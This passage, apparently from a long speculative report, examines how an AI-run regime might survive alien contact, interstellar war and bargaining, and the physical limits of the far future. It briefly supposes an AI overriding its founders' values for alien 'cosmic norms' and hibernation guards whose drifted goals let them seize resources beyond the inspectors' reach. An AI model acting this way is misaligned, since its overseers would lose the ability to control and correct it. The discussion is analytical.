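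Unless quiet aliens are already nearby, contact is a small danger for the first million years. Over billions of years, nobody yet knows whether it would be one of the largest dangers a regime faces or no danger at all.

### Contact at the frontier

A civilization with 10 million galaxies would control a region about a billion light years in radius, based on Hanson and colleagues' count of galaxies. If an outpost at the edge met aliens and asked the centre what to do, it would wait about 2 billion years for an answer. The outpost would have to decide for itself whether to fight, trade or hide, and distant outposts might make incompatible deals with the same neighbour.

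The founders could send each outpost a stored judge and rules about what the outpost may give away, but neither the judge nor the founders would have met an alien. The outpost would also have to read the aliens' messages to negotiate, and a clever enough message might change its goals or exploit a flaw in its software. It could have an isolated copy of itself read the messages first and then delete the copy, but it would still have to trust the copy's summary.

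### Borders and conquest

Hanson and colleagues mention wars over territory, peaceful borders, and the possibility that someone destroys everything, but they make no prediction about what happens after civilizations meet.

A border could last if an attacker stood to lose more than it could gain, as it would under defence-dominance. Neither side would have to trust the other or inspect its laws, as long as both could see that an invasion would fail. Each could then keep its original values indefinitely, though both would still be vulnerable to persuasion, sabotage and new methods of attack.

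Conquest requires a large military advantage. Olson assumes that every expanding civilization has already reached the limits of technology, so none can use better technology to take another's territory. If so, the advantage would come mostly from size. In the grabby aliens model, the earliest civilizations tend to hold the most territory, so a young civilization with one galaxy might meet an old one with 10 million. But the older civilization could bring only nearby forces to the battle within a reasonable time.

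The loser's values would survive only if the winner allowed it. Human conquerors have often kept local laws and officials because they needed help to govern, but a victorious AI could replace every official with a copy of itself.

Torres's argument that space has no Leviathan to keep the peace applies most strongly to strangers. The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019) that this Hobbesian picture is largely flawed, and that taking it too seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing in space. His worry about delay matters less for a singleton, which would lose little by being careful. Cook calculates that waiting 100 years before expanding at half the speed of light reduces the reachable volume by only about 0.000002%.

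The danger of war depends largely on how vulnerable the two sides are. Hobbes thought that people without a government live in fear partly because even the weakest can kill the strongest, for instance while they sleep. An order spread over a million galaxies would not be that vulnerable unless a weapon existed that could destroy all of them. Torres is probably right that no outside power would keep the peace, but each side might be safe enough not to need one.

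### Splitting galaxies instead of fighting over them

Suppose two powers, A and B, both claim the same 100 galaxies. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of taking all of them and B has a 40% chance. Each side would lose the equivalent of 10 galaxies by fighting. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 galaxies from war, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any peaceful split that gives A between 50 and 70 galaxies is better for both than fighting. Political scientists use the same kind of model to explain wars between states.

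The powers might still fight if they disagreed about who would win. Suppose B has a secret weapon and believes its own chance is 65%. It now expects 55 galaxies from war and won't accept fewer. A doesn't know about the weapon and still insists on at least 50, so together they demand more than the 100 galaxies available. B could show A the weapon, but A might then find a defence against it. If B only described it, A would have to consider that B might be bluffing.

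They might also fight because neither could credibly promise to keep the agreement. Suppose A and B split 100 galaxies 60 to 40, but A is growing faster and in a billion years will have an 80% chance of winning a war. After losses from the fighting, war would then be worth 70 galaxies to A and only 10 to B, so A could demand 90 and B would do no better by refusing. If B expects this, it may prefer to fight now, while war is still worth 30 galaxies to it. To prevent this, A might let B have the galaxies that are easiest to defend, or both might hand their border forces to a jointly built AI that enforced the treaty.

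The outcome also depends on how much each side wants the extra galaxies. Bostrom (2024) points out in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. A singleton with values like that would accept a poor settlement to avoid a war. An AI that wanted as much matter as possible would value the two options equally, so only the expected losses from fighting would deter it from war.

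That loss could be large even if the fighting destroyed nothing. In one of Cook's scenarios, an order from Earth that never fought would end up with about 49% of the territory it could have taken in an empty universe, or about 31% of the region we can still affect. Cook also considers a simple model in which all the orders fight until one is left, each with a chance of winning proportional to its territory. The order from Earth would then get its full territory about 31% of the time and nothing otherwise. On average it would do much better with peace, because cosmic expansion would keep the winner from reaching everything the losers had held.

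### Merging goals

Two powers could sometimes do better than just dividing territory. Suppose A wants as many happy minds as possible and tolerates a little misery among them, while B wants no misery anywhere. If they split the 100 galaxies 60 to 40, B has no say over what happens in A's 60.

They could instead build one successor to govern all 100. It might use 70 galaxies for A's happy minds and 30 for whatever else B wanted. Safeguards against misery would take up 5% of the resources in the 70. A would get the equivalent of 66.5 galaxies, which is more than 60, and B would get a region without misery.

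A merger requires a rough military balance, because otherwise the stronger side could impose its own goals. It also requires far more verification than a border does. Both sides would have to understand the successor well enough to know it wasn't secretly loyal to one of them, even though their hardware and software might be completely different. Both would also have to give up their weapons permanently. Handing them over 1% at a time would limit what either side could lose to cheating at each step, but a side that kept a hidden reserve could still seize everything at the end.

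If the two powers merged successfully, the region would again have a single highest authority. The compromise would preserve some of each power's values, but neither original institution would still rule. Someone who cared only about the values might consider this a success, but the merger would end the original singleton as an institution as surely as conquest would.

### Mutual destruction

A power losing a war might try to destroy everything the winner hoped to take. Cook suggests that, if vacuum decay is possible, the losing power could trigger it, and even a defender with overwhelming forces could not stop it. In one of Cook's illustrations, one civilization in a thousand triggers decay soon after arising, and the decay eventually destroys about half of the universe.

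Such a weapon could also keep the peace if each power believed that the other would use it rather than surrender. An order that valued its own survival would have to convince its enemies that it would use the weapon anyway. The threat would be more believable from an order that thought a future under its enemy would be worse than nothing. Military superiority and a strong defence would matter little, but false alarms would be a serious danger. If the chance of an accident setting off the weapons were one in a billion per year, both sides would have about a 37% chance of surviving for a billion years and almost no chance of surviving for 100 billion.

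If either side carried out the threat, no values would survive anywhere the decay could reach. Two orders that relied on deterrence would therefore have good reason to replace it with a treaty.

### Would it adapt to aliens before meeting them?

Other civilizations might influence a singleton long before any contact. Bostrom uses the term "cosmic host" for whatever entities have the most influence over the cosmos. They might be alien superintelligences, beings simulating our universe, or a god. Bostrom thinks a cosmic host probably exists, mainly because the universe may be infinite, other universes may exist, or we may be living in a simulation. Most of his candidates would be outside the observable universe, so his view is compatible with the finding that we may be alone in it.

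The members of the host might have "cosmic norms", or shared rules of cooperation, which they could develop through contact or by predicting one another's choices. Suppose a singleton wants animals to be treated well everywhere, including in places it can never visit. A distant civilization might protect the animals in its own territory only if it predicts that singletons like this one will respect some of its wishes in return. If the singleton works this out, it has a reason to respect those wishes, even though the two will never communicate.

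Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be better than humans at working out the norms and why it might be wise to follow them. It might also expect to meet members of the host later and want to be on good terms with them. He recommends that people design any superintelligence to be a "good cosmic citizen", which would cooperate widely and be willing to compromise on its own values.

A singleton could follow such norms without changing its final goals, as a merchant might learn foreign customs to trade. But Bostrom also suggests that the norms might have moral authority. A singleton that accepted this might let them override its founders' values. In an extreme case, an AI fully aligned with the host would shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist. It could then end its own rule because of aliens it had never met and might have misunderstood.

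This idea is much more speculative than the estimates of contact. The forum post *What can we say about the cosmic host* argues that it relies on poorly supported assumptions about what advanced AI systems and aliens would want and whether their thinking would converge. Even if there is a host, its members might disagree, and a singleton with no evidence about them could imagine norms to support almost any policy. Founders who wanted to preserve their values could let the AI bargain with distant civilizations but forbid it to give up certain goals. They would have to decide this early if, as Cook expects, an AI's values, way of making decisions and commitments may become locked in.

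### The era of isolation

The danger of meeting aliens or another singleton will not last forever, because more and more galaxies are passing beyond one another's cosmic horizon. According to Cook's calculations, about 150 billion years from now travel will be possible only within groups of galaxies bound together by gravity. Cook calls this the era of isolation. By about 200 billion years, even vacuum decay could no longer spread from one group to another.

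Isolation would make many borders more secure than any treaty could. If two rival orders were in different groups of galaxies, each would become supreme within its own reach and would be a singleton again. Rivals in the same group would still have to keep the peace or merge. New life could also evolve inside an order's territory, but the order would already be there and could decide whether to let it become a rival.

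A regime that lasted a trillion years would spend about 85% of that time in the era of isolation, when it would meet no one new from outside.

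## How long do physics and finite resources allow any civilization to last?

A regime with no remaining rivals would still depend on the matter and energy it held. *AGI and Lock-in* lists running out of usable resources as one of the few external limits on a dominant institution. A regime that kept its energy use steady would not reach this limit for far more than a trillion years. Physicists have debated whether careful use could postpone it forever.

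### A timeline of the far future

Freeman Dyson's *Time without end* (1979) works out many of the relevant dates, assuming that physicists already know the laws that matter and that these laws never change. Some evidence for the second assumption comes from a natural nuclear reactor that ran in a uranium deposit in Gabon about 2 billion years ago. The atoms it left behind show that the nuclear and electric forces change by no more than a few parts in 10^18 per year. But a change too slow for this test to detect could still add up over 10^18 years, so the later dates are less certain.

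The table combines Dyson's dates with dates from other researchers' work, including *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017).

| Event | Years from now | Source | How well established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth becomes unable to support complex life | About 1 billion | Hanson and colleagues | Good, though the date is uncertain |
| The Sun expands and ends all life on Earth | A few billion | *AGI and Lock-in* | Very good |
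| Most star formation ends | 1 to 10 billion | Sandberg and colleagues | Good, though a trickle may continue far longer |
| Other clusters of galaxies move out of reach | About 10^11 | Sandberg | Depends on dark energy |
| The last small stars go cold | About 10^14 | Dyson | Good |
| Galaxies lose most of their stars | About 10^19 | Dyson | Fair, since it follows from ordinary gravity |
| Protons decay, if they ever do | At least 10^34 | Sandberg and colleagues | Untested |
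| Solid matter slowly flows like a liquid | About 10^65 | Dyson | Extrapolated from well-tested theory |
| Black holes evaporate | About 10^67 to 10^100 | Hawking's theory | Widely accepted but never observed |

Proton decay matters most for a regime's hardware because all ordinary matter contains protons. Some theories predict it, but no experiment has detected it. *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) gives a minimum proton lifetime of only about 10^29 years. A higher minimum can also be right for particular forms of decay, because experiments rule out some forms much more firmly than others.

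Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes slowly radiate away their mass. One as heavy as the Sun would take about 10^67 years to disappear. Dyson's rough formula gives about 10^64 because it leaves out a numerical factor.

### The price of erasing a bit

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. A bit can be 0 or 1 before erasure but is always 0 afterwards. The lost information has to turn up as disorder somewhere else, usually as heat. If the surroundings have temperature T, erasing one bit takes at least

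E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin.

Faint radiation left over from the Big Bang keeps empty space at about 3 kelvin today, so erasing a bit of information there takes at least about 3 × 10^−23 joules. As the universe expands, this radiation cools and the minimum energy falls.

If the expansion keeps accelerating, space will never cool to absolute zero. Theory predicts that the cosmic horizon gives off its own radiation, at about 2.7 × 10^−30 kelvin. Nobody has measured this radiation, which would be far too faint to detect today. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the Big Bang's radiation will become colder than this in about 1.4 trillion years. Erasing a bit will then take about 2.6 × 10^−53 joules, and that amount will never fall further. One joule could then erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it can now.

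A regime would have to keep using energy to correct errors. To repair a record, it must find out which bits have flipped, and then either store that information or erase it. Erasing it takes energy, and storing it only delays the erasure, because the spare memory eventually fills up.

For the 10^15-bit record kept in 21 copies, about 21 trillion stored bits would flip each year at the failure rate assumed earlier. Identifying them all would produce about 240 trillion bits of information, and erasing that information at 3 kelvin would take at least 7 billionths of a joule a year. Over a billion years, that would be enough to lift an apple seven metres. The regime would need this energy for as long as it kept the record. If it turned the whole mass of the Earth into energy, it could maintain this one record for about 10^50 years.

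### What reversible computing can save

Computers can avoid most other erasures. Suppose a calculation takes a billion steps and ends in a yes or no. An ordinary computer might erase a billion intermediate bits. A reversible computer would keep them all, copy out the answer, and then run every step backwards to restore its memory to its initial state, leaving only the one-bit answer to be erased eventually.

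This doesn't stop errors from using up resources. It also doesn't help a regime that keeps learning, because a finite memory has to lose old information to make room for new.

A reversible computer also has to run slowly. Bennett and colleagues point out that driving a calculation forward creates a kind of friction, and the cost per step falls in proportion to the time each step takes. But if errors occur at a steady rate, slower steps leave time for more of them. When each step takes time τ, its total cost is

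a/τ + bτ,

where a measures friction and b measures errors. The cheapest speed is τ = √(a/b), and the cost is then 2√(ab). It can't reach zero unless friction or errors disappear completely.

### Dyson's scheme for endless thought

Dyson asked whether a society could have infinitely many thoughts using finite energy. He assumed that a mind depends on its structure and not on its material, so a colder version could have the same thoughts more slowly. At half the temperature, a mind would think half as fast and use half as much energy per thought, so it would need a quarter of the power.

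The mind also has to get rid of its waste heat, which limits how much slowing down can help. Dyson showed that the most heat a radiator can give off falls with the cube of its temperature. At half the temperature, the mind would produce a quarter of the heat but could shed only an eighth of it. Below a certain temperature, it would overheat because it would produce heat faster than it could radiate it away.

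Dyson proposed that the society hibernate: it would think for a while, then sleep while its radiator kept working. If its temperature and the share of time it spends awake both fall in proportion to t^−α, where t is the age of the universe, its average rate of thinking falls as t^−2α and its average power use as t^−3α. Over all future time, the number of thoughts is infinite if α is at most 1/2, and the total energy used is finite if α is more than 1/3.

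In Dyson's example, where α = 3/8, the society would double its total number of thoughts and use 29% of its remaining energy each time the universe became 16 times older. He estimated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could last forever on about as much energy as the Sun gives off in eight hours.

The society would also need an ever larger memory, or it would eventually have to forget its own origins. A digital memory made from a finite number of atoms has a fixed capacity. Dyson therefore suggested analog memory, which stores information in continuous quantities such as the angle between two stars. As the stars moved apart, the society could measure the angle more precisely and store more digits in it.

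Dyson's scheme relies on the surroundings getting colder without limit. When he wrote, astronomers had not yet discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating.

### Krauss and Starkman's reply

*Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (Krauss and Starkman, 2000) argues against endless thought in a universe like ours. Its main argument is that in an accelerating universe, the horizon's radiation would stop Dyson's society from cooling below about 10^−30 kelvin. Each thought would then require a fixed minimum amount of energy, so a finite store of energy could power only finitely many thoughts.

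They also argue that no civilization could think forever in any expanding universe, even one without this minimum temperature. Matter would spread out faster than machines could expand to collect it, so the total energy supply would be finite. The alarm clock that ended each hibernation would need power, and it would eventually break while nobody was awake to fix it. A regime could add more clocks, like the new drive added each year in Eubanks's example, but it would run out of matter to build them.

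Krauss and Starkman's most general argument is about memory. A civilization with finite memory has only finitely many possible states, so it must eventually either repeat its thoughts or erase old ones to make room, and each erasure uses energy. Reversible computing could let it keep repeating old thoughts, but Krauss and Starkman don't think that would count as life. It might still be enough for a ruler that only wanted its constitution to remain in force.

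Dyson accepted that hibernation would fail if the universe's expansion kept accelerating, according to *The Beginning and the End* (2013). But he argued that analog computers could save the core of his idea. An analog system isn't limited to a fixed number of states, so the argument from finite memory doesn't directly apply. However, it would be a poor way to store a regime's founding values, because error correction needs discrete data.

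Krauss and Starkman argue that no civilization can last forever, but they still allow a lifespan of more than 10^50 to 10^100 years, depending on the assumptions. Their argument therefore barely affects the claim that a regime could last a trillion years.

### Would it pay to sleep first?

If a joule can power 10^30 times as much computing in the distant future, a civilization might gather resources now and save them. Sandberg and colleagues propose that this is why nobody has seen aliens. Advanced civilizations may be "aestivating", or lying dormant while the universe is too warm. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the mass of the Earth, used late enough, could power more computing than the whole observable universe could if used today.

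The argument by Sandberg and colleagues depends on the assumption that a civilization must release its waste heat into the background radiation. The temperature of space would then determine the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

Bennett and colleagues reject this assumption. A civilization can put its waste heat into anything that isn't yet as disordered as it could be, and today's universe is full of such things. Suppose a regime has two identical tanks, one at 400 kelvin and one at 100, and each takes one joule to warm by one kelvin. An engine running on the difference can power a machine that erases bits and puts the waste heat in the cooler tank. By the time both tanks reach 250 kelvin, the machine can have erased up to

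ln(250² / (400 × 100)) / (k ln 2) ≈ 4.7 × 10^22 bits.

The temperature of space doesn't appear in this calculation, so the regime would get the same number of erasures today or in a trillion years. It has to ration order, and one unit of order erases one bit of error at any temperature.

Waiting would pay only after the regime had brought all the matter within its reach to the same temperature. The one remaining contrast would be with the colder sky. For matter at temperature R under a sky at temperature T, the number of bits the regime could erase is proportional to

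R/T − 1 − ln(R/T).

A regime that waited until the sky cooled to half the temperature of the matter could erase about 90 times as many bits as one that used up the temperature difference each time the sky cooled by 1%. But Bennett and colleagues think the regime could postpone even this advantage by enclosing some of the sky's radiation in an insulated box and using it as another tank, for as long as it could find matter to build boxes.

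The rebuttal is convincing about the present, because stars are radiating useful energy into space and a dormant regime would lose whatever it could have captured. Sandberg and colleagues anticipated this objection, noting that a typical star turns less than 0.1% of its mass into radiation, so the loss is small if the regime can convert the remaining mass into energy. That would be a reason not to hurry, but it doesn't show that waiting brings a 10^30-fold gain. Bennett and colleagues admit that their model leaves out features of real cosmology that might undermine both sides' arguments.

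### What if dark energy is fading?

Dark energy is the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. The horizon and its minimum temperature will be permanent only if dark energy stays strong enough to keep the expansion accelerating. In the standard theory, its density never changes, but recent measurements have raised doubts about this.

DESI, an instrument on a telescope in Arizona, maps the positions of millions of galaxies. In 2025, its data favoured dark energy that changes over time at 3.1 sigma when combined with measurements of the oldest light in the universe. *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026) reports that adding data on exploding stars gave between 2.8 and 4.2 sigma, depending on the catalogue. Chance alone would produce a 3.2 sigma result about once in 700 tries. Physicists usually wait for 5 sigma, which chance would produce about once in 1.7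 million tries, before claiming a discovery.

The evidence has since weakened in some analyses. In *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, Lahav and Shah (2026) explain that better calibration of the exploding stars has lowered the strongest results to between 3.2 and 3.4 sigma. *A Unified Tracer Analysis of DESI DR2 Baryon Acoustic Oscillations* (2026) reanalyses the DESI galaxies and gets the same range. A separate galaxy survey raises the figure to 4.1 sigma in *Dark Energy Survey* (2026), but that calculation uses an older catalogue of exploding stars.

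Lahav and Shah say that a 3.2 sigma result means odds of about five to one in favour of changing dark energy, and they call the case "Not Proven". Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of the Dark Energy Survey also don't quite fit the standard theory. A new telescope survey might settle whether dark energy is changing after about three years of observations, if the best estimates don't shift.

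The universe's expansion is still accelerating. But in the model that Lahav and Shah use as an illustration, matter dominates again in about 6 billion years and the expansion gradually slows towards zero. If that continued, there would be no minimum temperature and no permanent horizon beyond which distant galaxies are lost for ever. A regime could eventually reach more matter, but it could also meet more rivals, because the era of isolation might never begin.

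Dyson's scheme would again have the endlessly cooling universe it needs, but the objections about energy, alarm clocks and memory would remain. Krauss and Starkman also warn of a new danger in a flat universe dominated by matter, where gravity might keep assembling larger structures until they collapsed into black holes with any civilizations inside them.

Dark energy could also weaken so much that the universe collapsed in a "Big Crunch", which Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, calls a remote possibility. This would require something extra, such as a closed universe, and Lahav and Shah find that the data don't favour it. Dyson calculated that minds in a collapsing universe could have only finitely many thoughts, but under a rival "omega-point theory", computing could become unlimited before the end. If dark energy instead grew stronger for long enough, a "Big Rip" would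 tear atoms apart.

All these forecasts extend a simple formula fitted to the past, and that formula could be wrong about the next trillion years even if it describes the last 10 billion well.

### Calendar time and total thought

How many years a regime can last depends mainly on how long its hardware lasts, while the total amount of thinking it can do depends mainly on how much order it can use up.

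Sandberg and colleagues estimate what a civilization could do if it turned all the ordinary matter of a large supercluster, a group of galaxy clusters, into energy and released its waste heat into space. The first row of the table gives the result of Landauer's formula for the same energy at today's temperature.

| How the regime uses its energy | Working temperature | How long the energy lasts | Bits erased |
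|---|---|---|---|
| All at once, today | 3 K | No time at all | 10^85 |
| Steadily until an assumed date for proton decay | 8 millionths of a kelvin | 10^33 years | 10^90 |
| At the power of one large power plant | 10^−8 K | 6 × 10^44 years | 10^93 |
| As slowly as possible | Near 10^−30 K | Around 10^130 years | 10^115 |

The second row corrects an apparent error in the paper, which gives 10^80 bits although its figures for power and temperature imply about 10^90. The last two rows are possible only if the regime's hardware can outlast the proton's minimum lifetime.

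Using energy more slowly yields only modestly more erasures in these figures, because computing warms the regime above the temperature of space. Until the regime is close to the minimum temperature, using energy 10,000 times as slowly yields only 10 times as many erasures.

Dyson estimated that a human mind processes about 10^23 bits per second of experience. At that rate, 10^93 erasures would support one mind for about 3 × 10^62 years, or a trillion minds for about 3 × 10^50 years. Sleeping would make the regime last more calendar years but would not increase the amount of thinking it could do.

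### How a ruler might ration a finite stock

Energy could remain plentiful for a trillion years. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and fusing Jupiter's hydrogen could supply that for roughly 10^21 years.

If a singleton's energy use grew by 1% a year, within about 11,000 years it would need all the energy in the matter it could ever reach, including dark matter. It couldn't collect most of that matter in time, because no ship can travel faster than light. The singleton would therefore have to limit growth long before the stars began to fade.

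The ruler would also need a rule for spending its energy, and it could not last for ever by spending a fixed share of what remained. A regime that started with the energy of the supercluster and spent 1% of the remainder every billion years would, after about 26 trillion years, have too little left to erase a single bit, even at the minimum temperature. To last longer, it would have to spend a shrinking share as it aged, as Dyson's society does.

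If the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, distant galaxies will move out of reach, so an AI singleton would have a reason to send machines soon to bring their matter home. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that this could increase the mass of a supercluster by up to about 2,700 times, although the journeys would use up or lose more than 90% of the reachable matter. If the machines couldn't use gas or dark matter as fuel, the gain would be at least a hundred times smaller.

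### Would scarcity bring back conflict?

Suppose 100 branches of a regime share one store of energy. A branch that uses a unit of energy now gets one unit of thought. If the branches leave that unit until they can all use it more efficiently, it will produce ten units of thought, or 0.1 for each branch. A branch that cares only about its own future will take the energy now, even though all 100 would be better off if nobody did. If the branches were copies that shared one impersonal goal, they would save the energy for later.

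A ruler could instead give each branch its own store of energy. But if two branches start with equal stores, and one uses 1% of its remaining energy every million years while the other uses 0.5%, the branch that uses less will hold more than 99% of their combined remaining energy after a billion years. It might then be able to overpower the other. The ruler could prevent this by regularly evening out the stores, but that would leave each branch with little reason to save.

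Hibernation would also make a civilization dependent on whatever it left awake. Sandberg and colleagues suggest leaving automatic guards to keep out invaders and to stop parts of the civilization from starting early. These guards would be the only agents able to act for perhaps hundreds of billions of years. If their goals drifted, or they decided to use the energy themselves, the sleepers could not stop them. The regime could arrange for a few of its founding judges to wake from time to time and inspect the guards, but the guards would control whether the judges woke.
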